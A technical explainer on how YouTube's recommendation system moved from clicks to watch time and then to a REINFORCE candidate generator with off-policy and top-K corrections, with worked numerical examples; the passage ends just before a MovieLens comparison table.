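# YouTube's REINFORCE recommender and the move from clicks to long-term user value

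## How YouTube chooses videos, and the terms needed to follow it

YouTube's recommendation system selects the videos on a viewer's homepage and in the "Up Next" panel beside a video that is playing. YouTube says on its official blog that recommendations lead to more viewing than channel subscriptions or search. For years Google, which owns YouTube, trained the system to predict a viewer's immediate reaction to a video, at first whether they would click and later how many minutes they would watch. In the late 2010s, its engineers began training parts of the system with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its choices to increase its total reward over time. One of these parts uses an algorithm called REINFORCE. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how that part works and how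 it performed in live tests.

According to a YouTube help page for video makers, the system's goals are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Computers can't measure satisfaction directly, so engineers have to substitute a number computed from things they can record, such as clicks, watch time or survey answers. A system can raise that number without making anyone more satisfied.

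### Two stages, and one visit to the homepage

YouTube has too many videos to examine each one in detail on every visit. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts YouTube's scale at roughly a billion users and a hundred million videos, and notes that commercial recommenders often have only tens of milliseconds to respond. Google therefore splits the work into two stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes this design for YouTube. A candidate generator, which Google's papers also call a nominator, picks a few hundred videos from the whole catalogue for one viewer. A separate model, the ranker, then scores those videos and puts them in order.

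Suppose a viewer who has lately watched a lot of cooking videos and a little tennis opens the homepage. A candidate generator first turns this history into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as a position in an abstract space. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a digest of the Covington paper, describes the version used then. Every video had its own vector. The model averaged the vectors of the videos she had watched, did much the same with her searches, added demographic and geographic facts, and passed everything through a neural network. Training places videos close together if the same people tend to watch them, as Google's *Candidate generation overview* explains. The candidates are then the videos nearest to her position, which computers can find quickly even among millions.

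Many candidate generators run side by side, and each sends its own selection of videos to the ranker. Because only hundreds of videos remain at this stage, the ranker can use much more information about each one. The 2016 version used hundreds of features per video, and the most useful ones described the viewer's past interactions with that video and similar ones. It predicted how long the viewer would watch each video and sorted the videos by that figure. By 2019, according to Ie and colleagues, the ranker's score combined several objectives, including clicks and expected engagement.

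The highest-scoring videos then appear together on her screen as a set called a slate. Some systems adjust the slate before showing it. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google recommender for short videos, on an unnamed platform, with a last "packing" stage that adds variety and serves business goals. Finally, the system logs what it showed, what she clicked and how long she watched, and this log becomes training data for the next version.

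The REINFORCE model is one of the candidate generators. It nominates videos to the ranker, a second model with its own objectives, so it affects what people watch only through the ranker's choices. The ranker, in turn, can only order videos that some generator has nominated. This also affects learning from the logs. *CASP*, a 2026 paper on two-stage recommenders of this kind, traces gaps in the recorded data to the generator, because the generator determines which videos the ranker could have shown.

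### Predicting a response and choosing an action

A ranker that sorts videos by predicted watch time estimates only how long a viewer will watch a video if she sees it now. The estimate does not account for what she does after the video ends. Ie and colleagues call such a recommender myopic, and they describe most recommenders in practical use the same way.

A myopic recommender can miss the viewing that a video leads to. In an invented example, the ranker has two candidates for our viewer. One is a compilation of kitchen accidents, which she would watch for 12 minutes before putting the phone down. The other is the first episode of a cooking series, which she would watch for 8 minutes before watching the second episode for 10 and the third for 15. A myopic recommender would rank the compilation first because 12 minutes is more than 8. The series would rank first if the recommender counted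 the whole evening, because the three episodes add up to 33 minutes.

The second calculation is hard because the 10 and 15 minutes only happen if the system goes on to recommend episodes two and three, so the value of showing the first episode depends on the system's own later choices. The engineers therefore need a rule for choosing at every step. Researchers call the search for the best such rule "control" (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*), and reinforcement learning provides methods for it.

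### The vocabulary, on one evening of watching

The papers on YouTube describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. Each of its few parts corresponds to something in the viewer's evening.

The *state* is the information the system has about her at a given moment. Chen and colleagues represent it as a vector that a neural network updates based on what she watches and on context such as the device and the time. At eight o'clock, her state reflects weeks of cooking videos and some tennis. It changes slightly after she finishes the first episode.

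An *action* is a recommendation. In the REINFORCE model, an action is a single video, so there are millions of possible actions at every step. In SlateQ, the method Ie and colleagues developed, an action is an entire slate, and there are far more possible slates than videos.

The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. In the example above, it is minutes watched. In the REINFORCE model, it reflects several kinds of user activity, and the reward is zero for a video the viewer does not click.

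A *policy* is a rule that gives each video a probability of being recommended, given the state. Its notation is π(a|s), the probability of action *a* in state *s*. At eight o'clock, a policy might give the first cooking episode a probability of 2 percent and the compilation 1 percent, and divide the remaining 97 percent among the other videos in the catalogue.

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence: the state at eight o'clock, the video recommended, the reward, the new state, the next video, and so on until she leaves.

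*Discounting* settles how much later rewards count. Training multiplies each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future, so that the total credited to a recommendation at step *t* is

R = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With γ at 0.9, the first episode is worth 8 + 9 + 12.15, or about 29 minutes, and beats the compilation. With γ at 0.1, it is worth a little over 9 minutes and loses. In this example, the recommended video changes at a γ of about 0.28. At zero, the recommender is myopic.

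Ie and colleagues discount rewards by elapsed time instead of by step, since two visits to the homepage may be minutes or weeks apart. If the visits fall at times t₁ and t₂, the later reward is multiplied by γ raised to the power (t₂ − t₁)/c, where *c* sets the time scale. The period over which rewards are added up is a separate choice from the discount rate. Chen and colleagues added them up over 4 to 10 hours, so "long-term" in their paper covers too short a period to show whether viewers will be glad of their habits a year later.

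### Why the logs mislead

A chess program can learn by playing itself millions of times, but Chen and colleagues judged that no simulation could produce realistic viewing data for a recommender. The only way to find out how a viewer responds to a video is therefore to show it to a real person. Training has to rely mostly on the logs, which contain responses only to videos that earlier versions of the system showed. If no earlier version recommended a pottery channel to people who like cooking, the logs hold no clicks on it from those people, even if they would have loved it.

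Even among the videos that do appear in the log, unequal exposure biases training. Suppose the old system showed video A 900 times and video B 100 times, and viewers watched A for an average of 1 minute per showing and B for 3. B is the better recommendation, but the log contains 900 minutes of viewing for A and only 300 for B. Chen and colleagues show that, in a simple case, a system trained on such a log without correction ends up recommending each video with probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old system recommended it. Here that means 75 percent for A and 25 percent for B. They call this a "rich get richer" phenomenon.

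Su and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people respond to what they are shown, the system trains on those responses, and it then shows more of the same. Over time, users see a narrower range of material and much of the catalogue stays undiscovered. The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing some videos whose appeal is uncertain to learn about them, though this often lowers engagement in the short run.

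A model fitted to history tends to undervalue new uploads because old videos have had longer to collect views. This bias is simpler to fix. YouTube's engineers gave the 2016 candidate generator the age of each training example as an input, then set that input to zero when making live recommendations. According to The Morning Paper, this made a big difference.

The policy that collected the training data is called the behaviour policy. Learning is *on-policy* when this is also the policy that the engineers want to evaluate or improve, and *off-policy* when it is a different one. The REINFORCE model has to learn off-policy for two reasons. First, its logs arrive in batches several hours apart, and the model changes many times before a new version goes live. Second, it also trains on responses to videos that quite different recommenders chose, so its behaviour policy is a mixture of several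 systems, most of them outside the team's control. Off-policy correction gives each logged example more or less weight to make up for the mismatch. SlateQ's live test used an on-policy method.

### A/B tests

To find out whether a change helps, engineers run an A/B test. They randomly assign users to a control group, which keeps the old system, or a treatment group, which gets the new one, and then compare clicks, viewing time or survey answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance (a "statistically significant" one) can be attributed to the change. The main measure in the REINFORCE tests is ViewTime, the time users spend watching videos. Those tests ran for several days each, and the SlateQ test ran for three weeks.

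This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the method has limits. A test of a few days cannot detect an effect that takes months to build. The two groups also share training data and a catalogue of videos, which ought to be separate. In most of the REINFORCE tests the treatment group was small, so nearly all the data that trained the new model came from people using the old one. Both groups normally draw on the same catalogue, so if the new system helps an obscure video reach the people who would like it, the control group benefits too, and the results don't show the improvement as a difference between the groups.

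Su and colleagues avoided this last problem by dividing the videos as well as the users, for example by letting 5 percent of users explore 5 percent of the catalogue. Their system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Over three months, about 48 percent more videos in the treatment group earned over 10,000 positive interactions after the extra exposure had ended, an increase that an ordinary A/B test would not have shown.

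### A short timeline

Nearly everything outsiders know about how the system works internally comes from Google's papers and YouTube's public statements, which leave out key quantities. Chen and colleagues do not publish the reward formula. Ie and colleagues cap each trajectory at "N days" but give neither N nor the time scale *c* of their discounting. Publication dates are also only a rough guide to when a method was in use.

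- 2008: YouTube ranks videos by popularity on one big "Trending" page.
- 2010: Recommendations rest on which videos people watch within the same short period, usually a day. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) credits them with 60 percent of clicks on the homepage.
- 2011: The target is clicks and views, as a YouTube speaker later recalls in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*.
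- 2012: YouTube adds watch time. Views drop by 20 percent at once.
- Later in the 2010s: Satisfaction surveys join the signals.
- 2016: Covington and Adams publish the two-stage design built on neural networks.
- December 2018 to February 2019: Chen and colleagues release and then present the REINFORCE paper.
- June 2019: Ie and colleagues publish the full account of SlateQ.
- September 2019: Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe a ranker that balances several competing objectives.
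- 2020s: Google researchers publish rewards built on survey answers and on return visits.
- 2025: *PLUM* (2025) reports tests at YouTube of a candidate generator built on a language model.
- October 2026: YouTube announces that recommendations for Shorts, its short-video format, will favour original material, as reported by Romero (2026), in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*.

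## From clicks to watch time, 2012 to 2016

In early 2011 Cristos Goodrow, an engineer from Google's product search, took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube. The team cared most about views and had trained the recommendation algorithm to maximize clicks. Views rose sharply. But Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) that the engineers then found people often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any.

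Goodrow's usual example is a boxing match. A user who wants footage of a recent fight clicks on a thumbnail of a knockout punch, but the video shows a man in his living room talking about the punch. The user backs out and tries another video, which also shows someone talking. An algorithm that counts clicks scores five of these useless videos five times as high as one video of the fight.

Some video makers earned their living from this. The "Reply Girls" posted rambling replies to popular videos, copied the original videos' tags so that their replies would appear alongside, and wore low-cut tops in the thumbnails to attract clicks. After YouTube changed its ranking, one maker of misleading videos complained to Goodrow that he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

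### The switch of March 2012

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, describe the resistance in *Stretch* (2018), a chapter of John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters*. Google's search engine was built to send people to the right page as fast as possible, and many colleagues felt that keeping them on the site went against Google's principles. Creators and users judged videos by views, which would fall. Revenue would fall too, at least at first, because ads ran only before a video started.

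Goodrow put the disagreement to colleagues as a puzzle about someone searching YouTube for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie one by the end. The people from Google Search wanted to rank the short video first. Goodrow wanted the long one first because, he argued, viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. His argument assumed that more watch time means a happier viewer, which was the point in dispute.

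Goodrow won the argument after six months, and on March 15, 2012 YouTube launched recommendations optimized for watch time. Three weeks later he told WNYC Studios that ranking by clicks is like a salesperson recommending the camera that most people buy, while ranking by watch time is like asking customers afterwards how much they liked the camera. In October YouTube began adjusting its search results for watch time too.

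YouTube explained the reasoning to creators in a blog post that August. The company wanted to suggest videos that increased viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter", and it said that what counted was a video's contribution to a longer viewing session. This target is more ambitious than the length of one view, and the ranking model that Google's engineers published four years later does not optimize for it directly.

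### What happened to views and viewing time

Views fell by about a fifth as soon as the ranking changed. By May 2012 they were 28 percent below their December level, according to Ad Age figures in MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012). The new ranking can't explain all of the decline, because Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012) dates its start to January, two months before the switch. YouTube was already steering people towards longer and more professional videos by then.

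Softpedia also gives the average time spent on each view: 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 by that spring. (Business Insider later described a rise from one minute to four, probably a misreading of a rise *by* one minute.) The average is weak evidence that people watched more, because it would also rise if an algorithm stopped recommending videos that people abandon after four seconds, even if total watch time did not grow.

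Total viewing is the better measure, but the public figures are inconsistent. Ad Age reported that minutes on YouTube had grown by 57 percent to 61 billion in March 2012, but the new ranking was live for only the second half of that month, so most of the growth must have come earlier. Softpedia reported that total viewing time dipped along with views. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* lists minutes per viewer as measured by the audience-measurement firm comScore. Between September 2011 and September 2012, YouTube's figure rose by 11 percent, compared with 20 percent for all the video sites comScore tracked. YouTube's figure climbed from 418 minutes in February 2012 to 525 in July, then fell to 419 in September.

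YouTube had better evidence, since it could compare users with and without the change. In its August post, the company reported that viewing time across the site increased immediately and kept growing, but it gave no numbers. An increase is believable, but outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, YouTube's leaders set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing per day by the end of 2016, which Wojcicki and Goodrow describe as a tenfold increase. To make the goal sound achievable, they pointed out that the target was less than 20 percent of the time the world spent watching television. Goodrow told his boss he would resign if YouTube missed the deadline.

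The goal shaped everyday engineering. After 2012, Goodrow writes, the company "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". Engineers looked for changes that would add as little as 0.2 percent, and in 2016 they found about 150. If each had added 0.2 percent, the combined increase in viewing would have been about 35 percent. YouTube passed a billion hours that autumn, and *You know what's cool?* (Goodrow, 2017) announced it the following February.

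The goal came up again in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, where Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," as the newspaper Dawn reported. He also said YouTube would regard relentless scrolling as a failure, according to Channels TV's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). For 2012 to 2016, the first statement is hard to reconcile with his own email and the August 2012 announcement. It fits later years better, since YouTube had begun to factor user satisfaction into recommendations by 2015. In March the jury found Google and Meta liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. YouTube has appealed.

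### How the 2016 model turns minutes into a score

In 2016, Covington and colleagues gave the first detailed public account of a YouTube model trained on watch time. They chose watch time because, as Goodrow had argued, ranking by click rate tends to promote deceptive videos that people don't finish.

Watch time shapes both stages of YouTube's recommender. The candidate generator learns from videos that users finished, not from clicks alone. Its training data draws on all YouTube viewing, including videos embedded in other websites, because a model trained only on its own recommendations would rarely recommend anything new. Each user contributes the same number of examples so that a small group of very heavy viewers doesn't dominate.

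The ranker predicts how many minutes of viewing will follow each impression, meaning each time YouTube shows a given video to a given person. Most impressions lead to no viewing and a few lead to hours of it. Ordinary regression handles this pattern badly, so the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. A neural network processes the features of the viewer and the video, and its last layer is a logistic regression that produces a probability *p*. Training normally weights all examples equally, but here a clicked impression is weighted in proportion to the time the viewer then spent watching, and an unclicked one has a weight of 1.

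To see what this does, take *N* impressions that look identical to the model. Viewers clicked on *k* of them and watched for T₁, T₂, … up to T_k minutes. Write ΣT for the total. Training picks the *p* that minimizes

loss = −ΣT · log(p) − (N − k) · log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = ΣT / (N − k)

The left side is the odds, the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no". The right side is total minutes watched divided by the number of unclicked impressions. The engineers want total minutes divided by *all* impressions, ΣT / N. When clicks are rare, the two ratios are nearly equal.

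Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for an average of 4 minutes, or 200 minutes in total. The learned odds are 200/950, or 0.21, close to the true average watch time of 200/1,000, or 0.20 minutes per impression. When the system is live, it computes the odds by raising *e* to the power of the network's raw output and uses the result as the predicted watch time.

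### When the approximation fails

The odds overstate the true value by a factor of 1/(1 − P), where P is the share of impressions that people click. The error is about 5 percent at a click rate of 5 percent, but the estimate is double the true value at 50 percent and ten times the true value at 90 percent.

This error can change the ranking because it favours videos with higher click rates. If every video had the same click rate, all the scores would be inflated equally and the ranking would not change. In the invented figures below, video C gets more watch time per impression than video B, but the model would rank B first.

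| | Video A | Video B | Video C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| Average minutes per click | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.20 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Learned odds | 0.21 | 4.00 | 3.33 |

The problem is small on a homepage full of thumbnails, where people ignore most of what they see. It would be serious in a feed where videos play automatically, because almost every impression would count as a click, leaving hardly any unclicked ones to divide by. Adding each clicked impression to the training data a second time, as an unclicked example with a weight of 1, easily fixes this by making the denominator *N*, so that the odds equal the true average.

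Clicks would still matter even if the estimate were perfect, because minutes per impression equal the click rate multiplied by the average viewing time after a click. If a misleading thumbnail triples video A's click rate to 15 percent and halves the average viewing time to 2 minutes, the video's score rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Clickbait lowers the score only when viewers leave quickly enough to more than cancel out the extra clicks. Wilson tested this from a creator's side in *Clickbait Works!*, using click-through data that YouTube began releasing in 2018, and found that click-through rate was by far the best predictor of whether a new video got views from recommendations. That is a correlation, and YouTube's ranking had changed since 2016, but one would expect this result from a score that includes the click rate.

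### The offline comparison

Covington and colleagues tested versions of the ranker on impressions held back from training. They took pairs of videos shown to the same user on one page, one clicked and one not. If the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. The loss was the mispredicted share of all watch time in the test.

The loss was 41.6 percent for a network with no hidden layers (intermediate stages of computation), 36.9 percent with one small hidden layer, and 34.6 percent with three larger ones. The engineers then retrained the best network with clicked and unclicked impressions weighted equally, so that it learned to predict clicks alone, and the loss rose by 4.1 percent.

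As they noted, that result is unsurprising, because the test measures errors in minutes of watch time and only one of the two models was trained on watch time. The comparison shows that the weighting works as intended, but not whether viewers were better off, and the paper gives no live test results for the weighting.

### What watch time misses

The most obvious problem with watch time is that it depends on video length. Goodrow told WNYC Studios that the amount of time watched mattered, not just the percentage of the video. A viewer who quits a 50-minute lecture after 10 minutes therefore counts twice as much as one who finishes a 5-minute lesson. YouTube warned creators in 2012 that padding a video could backfire because bored viewers leave, but a long video can still accumulate more minutes. Zhao (2024) calls this duration bias and describes a common correction, comparing each video only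 with others of similar length. Ranking by the percentage watched instead would favor short videos. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) specifically criticizes weighted logistic regression for poor handling of both varied video lengths and the few extremely long views that can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

Watch time also counts minutes that viewers later regret. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Training a model on watch time rewards recommendations that lead to such evenings, which is why YouTube added surveys. Critics also said the metric rewarded outlandish and offensive videos (Fortune, 2019).

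The third omission is everything that happens after the video ends. In the earlier example of the cooking series, the log contains the 25 minutes the viewer later spends on episodes two and three, but training credits those minutes to the impressions of those episodes and none to the recommendation that got her started. The model predicts watch time and adjusts to her past behaviour, for instance by ranking a video lower this afternoon if she ignored it this morning, but it is still myopic because it doesn't account for what she watches next.

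YouTube's engineers could still detect some later effects by measuring watch time across the whole site when they tested a change. Wojcicki and Goodrow report that the company stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on the stove. Watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and then grown, as people found videos they liked better.

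## How the REINFORCE recommender learns from other systems' logs

Unlike the 2016 ranker, the REINFORCE candidate generator is trained to credit each clicked recommendation with the total reward from viewing in the hours that follow. Learning from the logs is difficult because most of the recommendations in them came from other systems or older versions of the model, and because viewers saw each one as part of a page of videos. Chen and colleagues start from a standard learning rule and add a correction for each problem.

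### The objective and its gradient

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J. If θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, then

J(θ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E is the average over all the trajectories that could result if this policy made every recommendation. To improve the policy, the engineers need the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. The obstacle is that J depends on how viewers react, and nobody has a formula for that.

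REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets by without one. It relies on a fact from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Write P(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ and R(τ) for its total reward. Then

∇J = Σ R(τ) · ∇P(τ) = Σ P(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log P(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories, so engineers can estimate it from a sample of them. P(τ) is a product of the policy's probabilities for each recommendation and the viewer's probabilities for each reaction. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The viewer's terms don't contain θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out. A recommendation also can't affect rewards that came before it, so each one needs only the reward from that point on, R(t):

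∇J = E[ Σ R(t) · ∇log π(a(t)|s(t)) ]

Training therefore raises the probability of each sampled recommendation in that state, in proportion to the reward that followed. Chen and colleagues say they discount the later rewards in R(t) to make the estimate less noisy.

The main alternative to REINFORCE is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Chen and colleagues rejected it because such methods can become unstable when combined with neural networks and often need heavy tuning. Rawat points out that they report no experiment comparing Q-learning with REINFORCE.

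### The viewer's state and millions of videos

The model summarizes a viewer's history with a recurrent neural network, which reads events in order and updates a running summary after each one. The state starts as a vector of zeros. After the viewer watches a video with input vector *u*, the state becomes

s(new) = z ⊙ tanh(s) + i ⊙ tanh(W·u)

Here tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, W is a matrix that the model learns, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The vectors z and i are "gates" with entries between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current state and the new video. They control how much of the old state remains and how much the video adds, so a single tennis clip can leave most of a long cooking history intact. The engineers tried two recurrent designs that are more common, but chose this one, the Chaos Free RNN, because it was stable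 and needed little computation. Videos that the viewer ignored don't change the state, because the engineers assumed she probably never noticed them.

Every video also has a second vector, *v*, which the model uses for choosing. The dot product s·v is the video's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(s·v(a)/T) / Σ exp(s·v(b)/T)

The sum runs over every video *b* in the catalogue. T is a "temperature", normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly.

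Computing that sum for millions of videos at every training step would take too long, so the engineers use sampled softmax, which estimates the sum from a sample of videos. Liu, Yen and colleagues (2022) report in *Practical Counterfactual Policy Learning for Top-𝐾 Recommendations* that subsampling of this kind often makes the learned policy worse.

When the system is live, a nearest-neighbour search finds the M videos with the highest scores, and a softmax over those M gives their probabilities. To nominate K of them, the system takes a few of the most probable and, for exploration, draws the rest at random from the others. A textbook exploration method would sometimes pick from the whole catalogue, but Chen and colleagues ruled this out because it would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations.

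### Reweighting the logs

The gradient formula assumes that the new policy π produced the trajectories, but they came from the behaviour policy β. Importance weighting therefore counts each logged example according to how much likelier it would have been under the new policy. The exact weight for a recommendation at step *t* is

ω = [d_π(s(t)) / d_β(s(t))] × [π(a(t)|s(t)) / β(a(t)|s(t))] × [the product of π/β over all later steps]

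The ratio of the two *d* terms compares how often each policy brings viewers into this state. The middle ratio compares how likely each policy is to recommend this video in that state. The long product is necessary because R(t) includes rewards that depended on the old systems' later recommendations, which the new policy might not have made.

With this weight the estimate is right on average, but it can be extremely noisy. Suppose that at each step the ratio π/β is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The average ratio is 1, and so is the average product over 20 steps. But a trajectory with ten high and ten low ratios has a weight of only 0.056, while one with 20 high ratios has a weight of about 3,300. The standard deviation of the weights is about 9, and a few trajectories with very large weights would dominate the estimate.

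Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the middle ratio:

∇J ≈ Σ [π(a(t)|s(t)) / β(a(t)|s(t))] · R(t) · ∇log π(a(t)|s(t))

This "first-order approximation" adjusts for which video the old systems picked in a given state, but not for how often the new policy would reach that state or what it would recommend afterwards.

The cooking series from earlier shows how the first-order approximation can go wrong. Suppose the viewer watches 8 minutes of the first episode, then watches 25 more minutes if the system offers her the rest of the series and leaves if it doesn't. The old systems made that offer one time in ten, so the first episode's average return in the log is 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 minutes. The new policy would make the offer nine times in ten, raising the true average to 8 + 22.5 = 30.5. With the approximation, the model still learns from the 10.5 and favors the 12-minute compilation of kitchen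 accidents. Including the ratio for the next step would fix this. Evenings with the offer would get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the others 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, making the weighted average 30.5.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting loss of reward has an upper limit, which depends on how far apart the two policies are on average. This guarantee weakens as the policies diverge, and the engineers expected a large divergence. They ruled out methods that keep the new policy close to the old one, because YouTube's catalogue and its viewers' habits change so fast that the policy has to change substantially too.

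### Estimating the behaviour policy

The remaining ratio requires β(a|s), the probability that the earlier systems would have recommended this video in this state. Chen and colleagues couldn't record this probability whenever a system made a recommendation, partly because they didn't control most of the systems. Some of those systems are also deterministic, meaning they always choose the same video in a given state. Their recorded probabilities would all be 0 or 1, which wouldn't reflect how rarely the whole mixture of systems shows a video.

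The engineers instead estimate β by adding a second softmax, or "head", to the network. The head takes the same user state as the main policy and learns to predict which video the earlier systems chose. If one system always picks video A for a certain kind of viewer, another always picks B, and each supplies half of the recommendations, the head learns a probability of 50 percent for each. The idea comes from a 2010 paper by Strehl and colleagues, who estimated how often each action occurred overall. YouTube's estimate also depends on the user, since a tennis video that is rare across the site may be common on the homepages of tennis fans.

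The two heads learn from different examples. The main policy learns only from recommendations with a nonzero reward, because a reward of zero contributes nothing to the gradient. The behaviour head trains on all the recommendations, clicked or not, and does not use rewards. If it trained only on the clicked ones, it would overestimate how often the old systems had shown appealing videos.

Training the behaviour head also must not alter the user state, which should reflect what earns reward and not just what the old systems tended to show. The engineers therefore stop the head's gradient before it reaches the recurrent network, so errors in predicting the old systems' choices adjust only the second softmax. They also tried two separate networks, which used more computing power and brought no improvement.

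Errors in β matter most for rarely shown videos. If the true probability is 0.1 percent and the head estimates 0.05 percent, the weight is twice what it should be. Rawat notes that no weight can make up for videos the old systems never showed. *CASP* proposes checking before launch whether the logs cover enough of what a new generator and ranker would show to evaluate them.

### A simulation with ten items

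Chen and colleagues demonstrate the correction in a simulation with ten items. Item *i* earns a reward of *i*, from 1 for the worst item to 10 for the best. The logging policy shows item *i* with probability (11 − *i*)/55, so the worst item appears ten times as often as the best.

Without correction, training maximizes the sum of β(i)·r(i)·log π(i), subject to the probabilities π(i) adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero under this constraint shows that each π(i) is proportional to β(i)·r(i), as in the earlier example of videos A and B. Here, that makes π(i) proportional to i·(11 − i). These products add up to 220.

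| Item | Reward | Share of the log | Policy without correction | Policy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 14.5% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 5.5% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 100% |

The best item ends up with 10/220, or 4.5 percent, the same as the worst. The mean reward is 5.5, which is higher than the logging policy's 4 but no better than choosing items at random.

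With correction, β cancels out. On average, each training step changes the score of item *j* in proportion to

π(j) · (r(j) − r̄)

where r̄ is the mean reward under the current policy. If training starts with equal probabilities, r̄ is 5.5, so items 6 to 10 gain and items 1 to 5 lose. That raises r̄, and more items fall below the average. In the end only item 10 is left, and the reward is 10. The policy reaches this point regardless of how lopsided the log was, provided that every item appears in it.

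The simulation has no user state, and one recommendation doesn't affect the next. It therefore tests only the ratio that the first-order approximation keeps. It doesn't measure how much harm comes from dropping the other ratios.

### From one video to a page of videos

A policy that puts all its probability on the best item is ideal for recommending one video. But YouTube shows many at once, and a candidate generator that puts all its probability on one video provides little information for choosing the others. In principle, training could treat each possible set of videos as a single action, but millions of videos form far too many sets for this to be practical.

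Chen and colleagues simplify the problem with two assumptions. A viewer interacts with at most one video in the set, and the expected return from a video doesn't depend on which others are in the set. They also assume that the system fills the set by drawing K times from the softmax and removing duplicates. If a video has probability *p* on each draw, the chance that all K draws miss it is (1 − p)^K. The chance that it makes the set is therefore

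α = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Training should now raise the rewards weighted by α instead of by *p*. By the chain rule, the gradient of α is its derivative with respect to *p* times the gradient of *p*. The new update is therefore the old one times a multiplier:

λ = dα/dp = K · (1 − p)^(K−1)

With K = 1, the multiplier is 1, so nothing changes. With K = 16, the value used in the live system, the multiplier behaves as follows.

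| Probability per draw, *p* | Chance of making the set, α | Multiplier, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 5% | 56% | 7.4 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 97% | 0.56 |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 0.0005 |

When a promising video has a probability of 1 percent, the push to raise it is almost 14 times as strong as before. Once the probability reaches 20 percent, the video is nearly certain to be in the set, and raising it further would do little. The push therefore weakens, which leaves probability for other good videos.

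In a second simulation, one item has a reward of 10, another 9, and eight others 1 each. The log contains all ten equally often, and the system picks two. With only the standard correction, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the first item. With the top-K multiplier, it splits the probability between the two best items, at roughly 60 and 40 percent by Rawat's reading of the chart. The optimum for the stated objective is 10/19 and 9/19, or about 53 and 47 percent. Two draws from that optimum yield an average reward of 14.3, compared with 10 for a policy that draws the first item twice.

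The real benefit could be smaller. Liu and colleagues note that the method samples with replacement during training but without replacement when deployed. A system that shows the two highest-scoring items would earn 19 under either policy, as long as the second-best item still scored above the eight poor ones. Chen and colleagues found that the standard correction preserves this order, but the policy no longer reflects how much better the second item is than the rest. With noisy data and millions of videos, the order may also become less accurate, because the policy learns little more about an item once its probability is near zero.

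### Where the two assumptions fail

Viewers can open several videos from one page, which breaks the assumption that they interact with only one. The independence assumption also fails whenever videos compete with or complement each other. Two almost identical bread recipes may each be worth recommending, but the second adds little once the first is on the page, and the formula still gives both full value. A video's position on the page matters too. SlateQ, the subject of a later section, handles competition by modelling how a viewer chooses among the videos on a page.

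Even so, the simplified method performed fairly well in an outside comparison. Liu and colleagues turned MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, into simulated recommendation logs. An old policy recommended films, and the learning methods received ratings only for those films. The scores below are average rewards on held-out data, multiplied by 100, with ten recommendations at a time.

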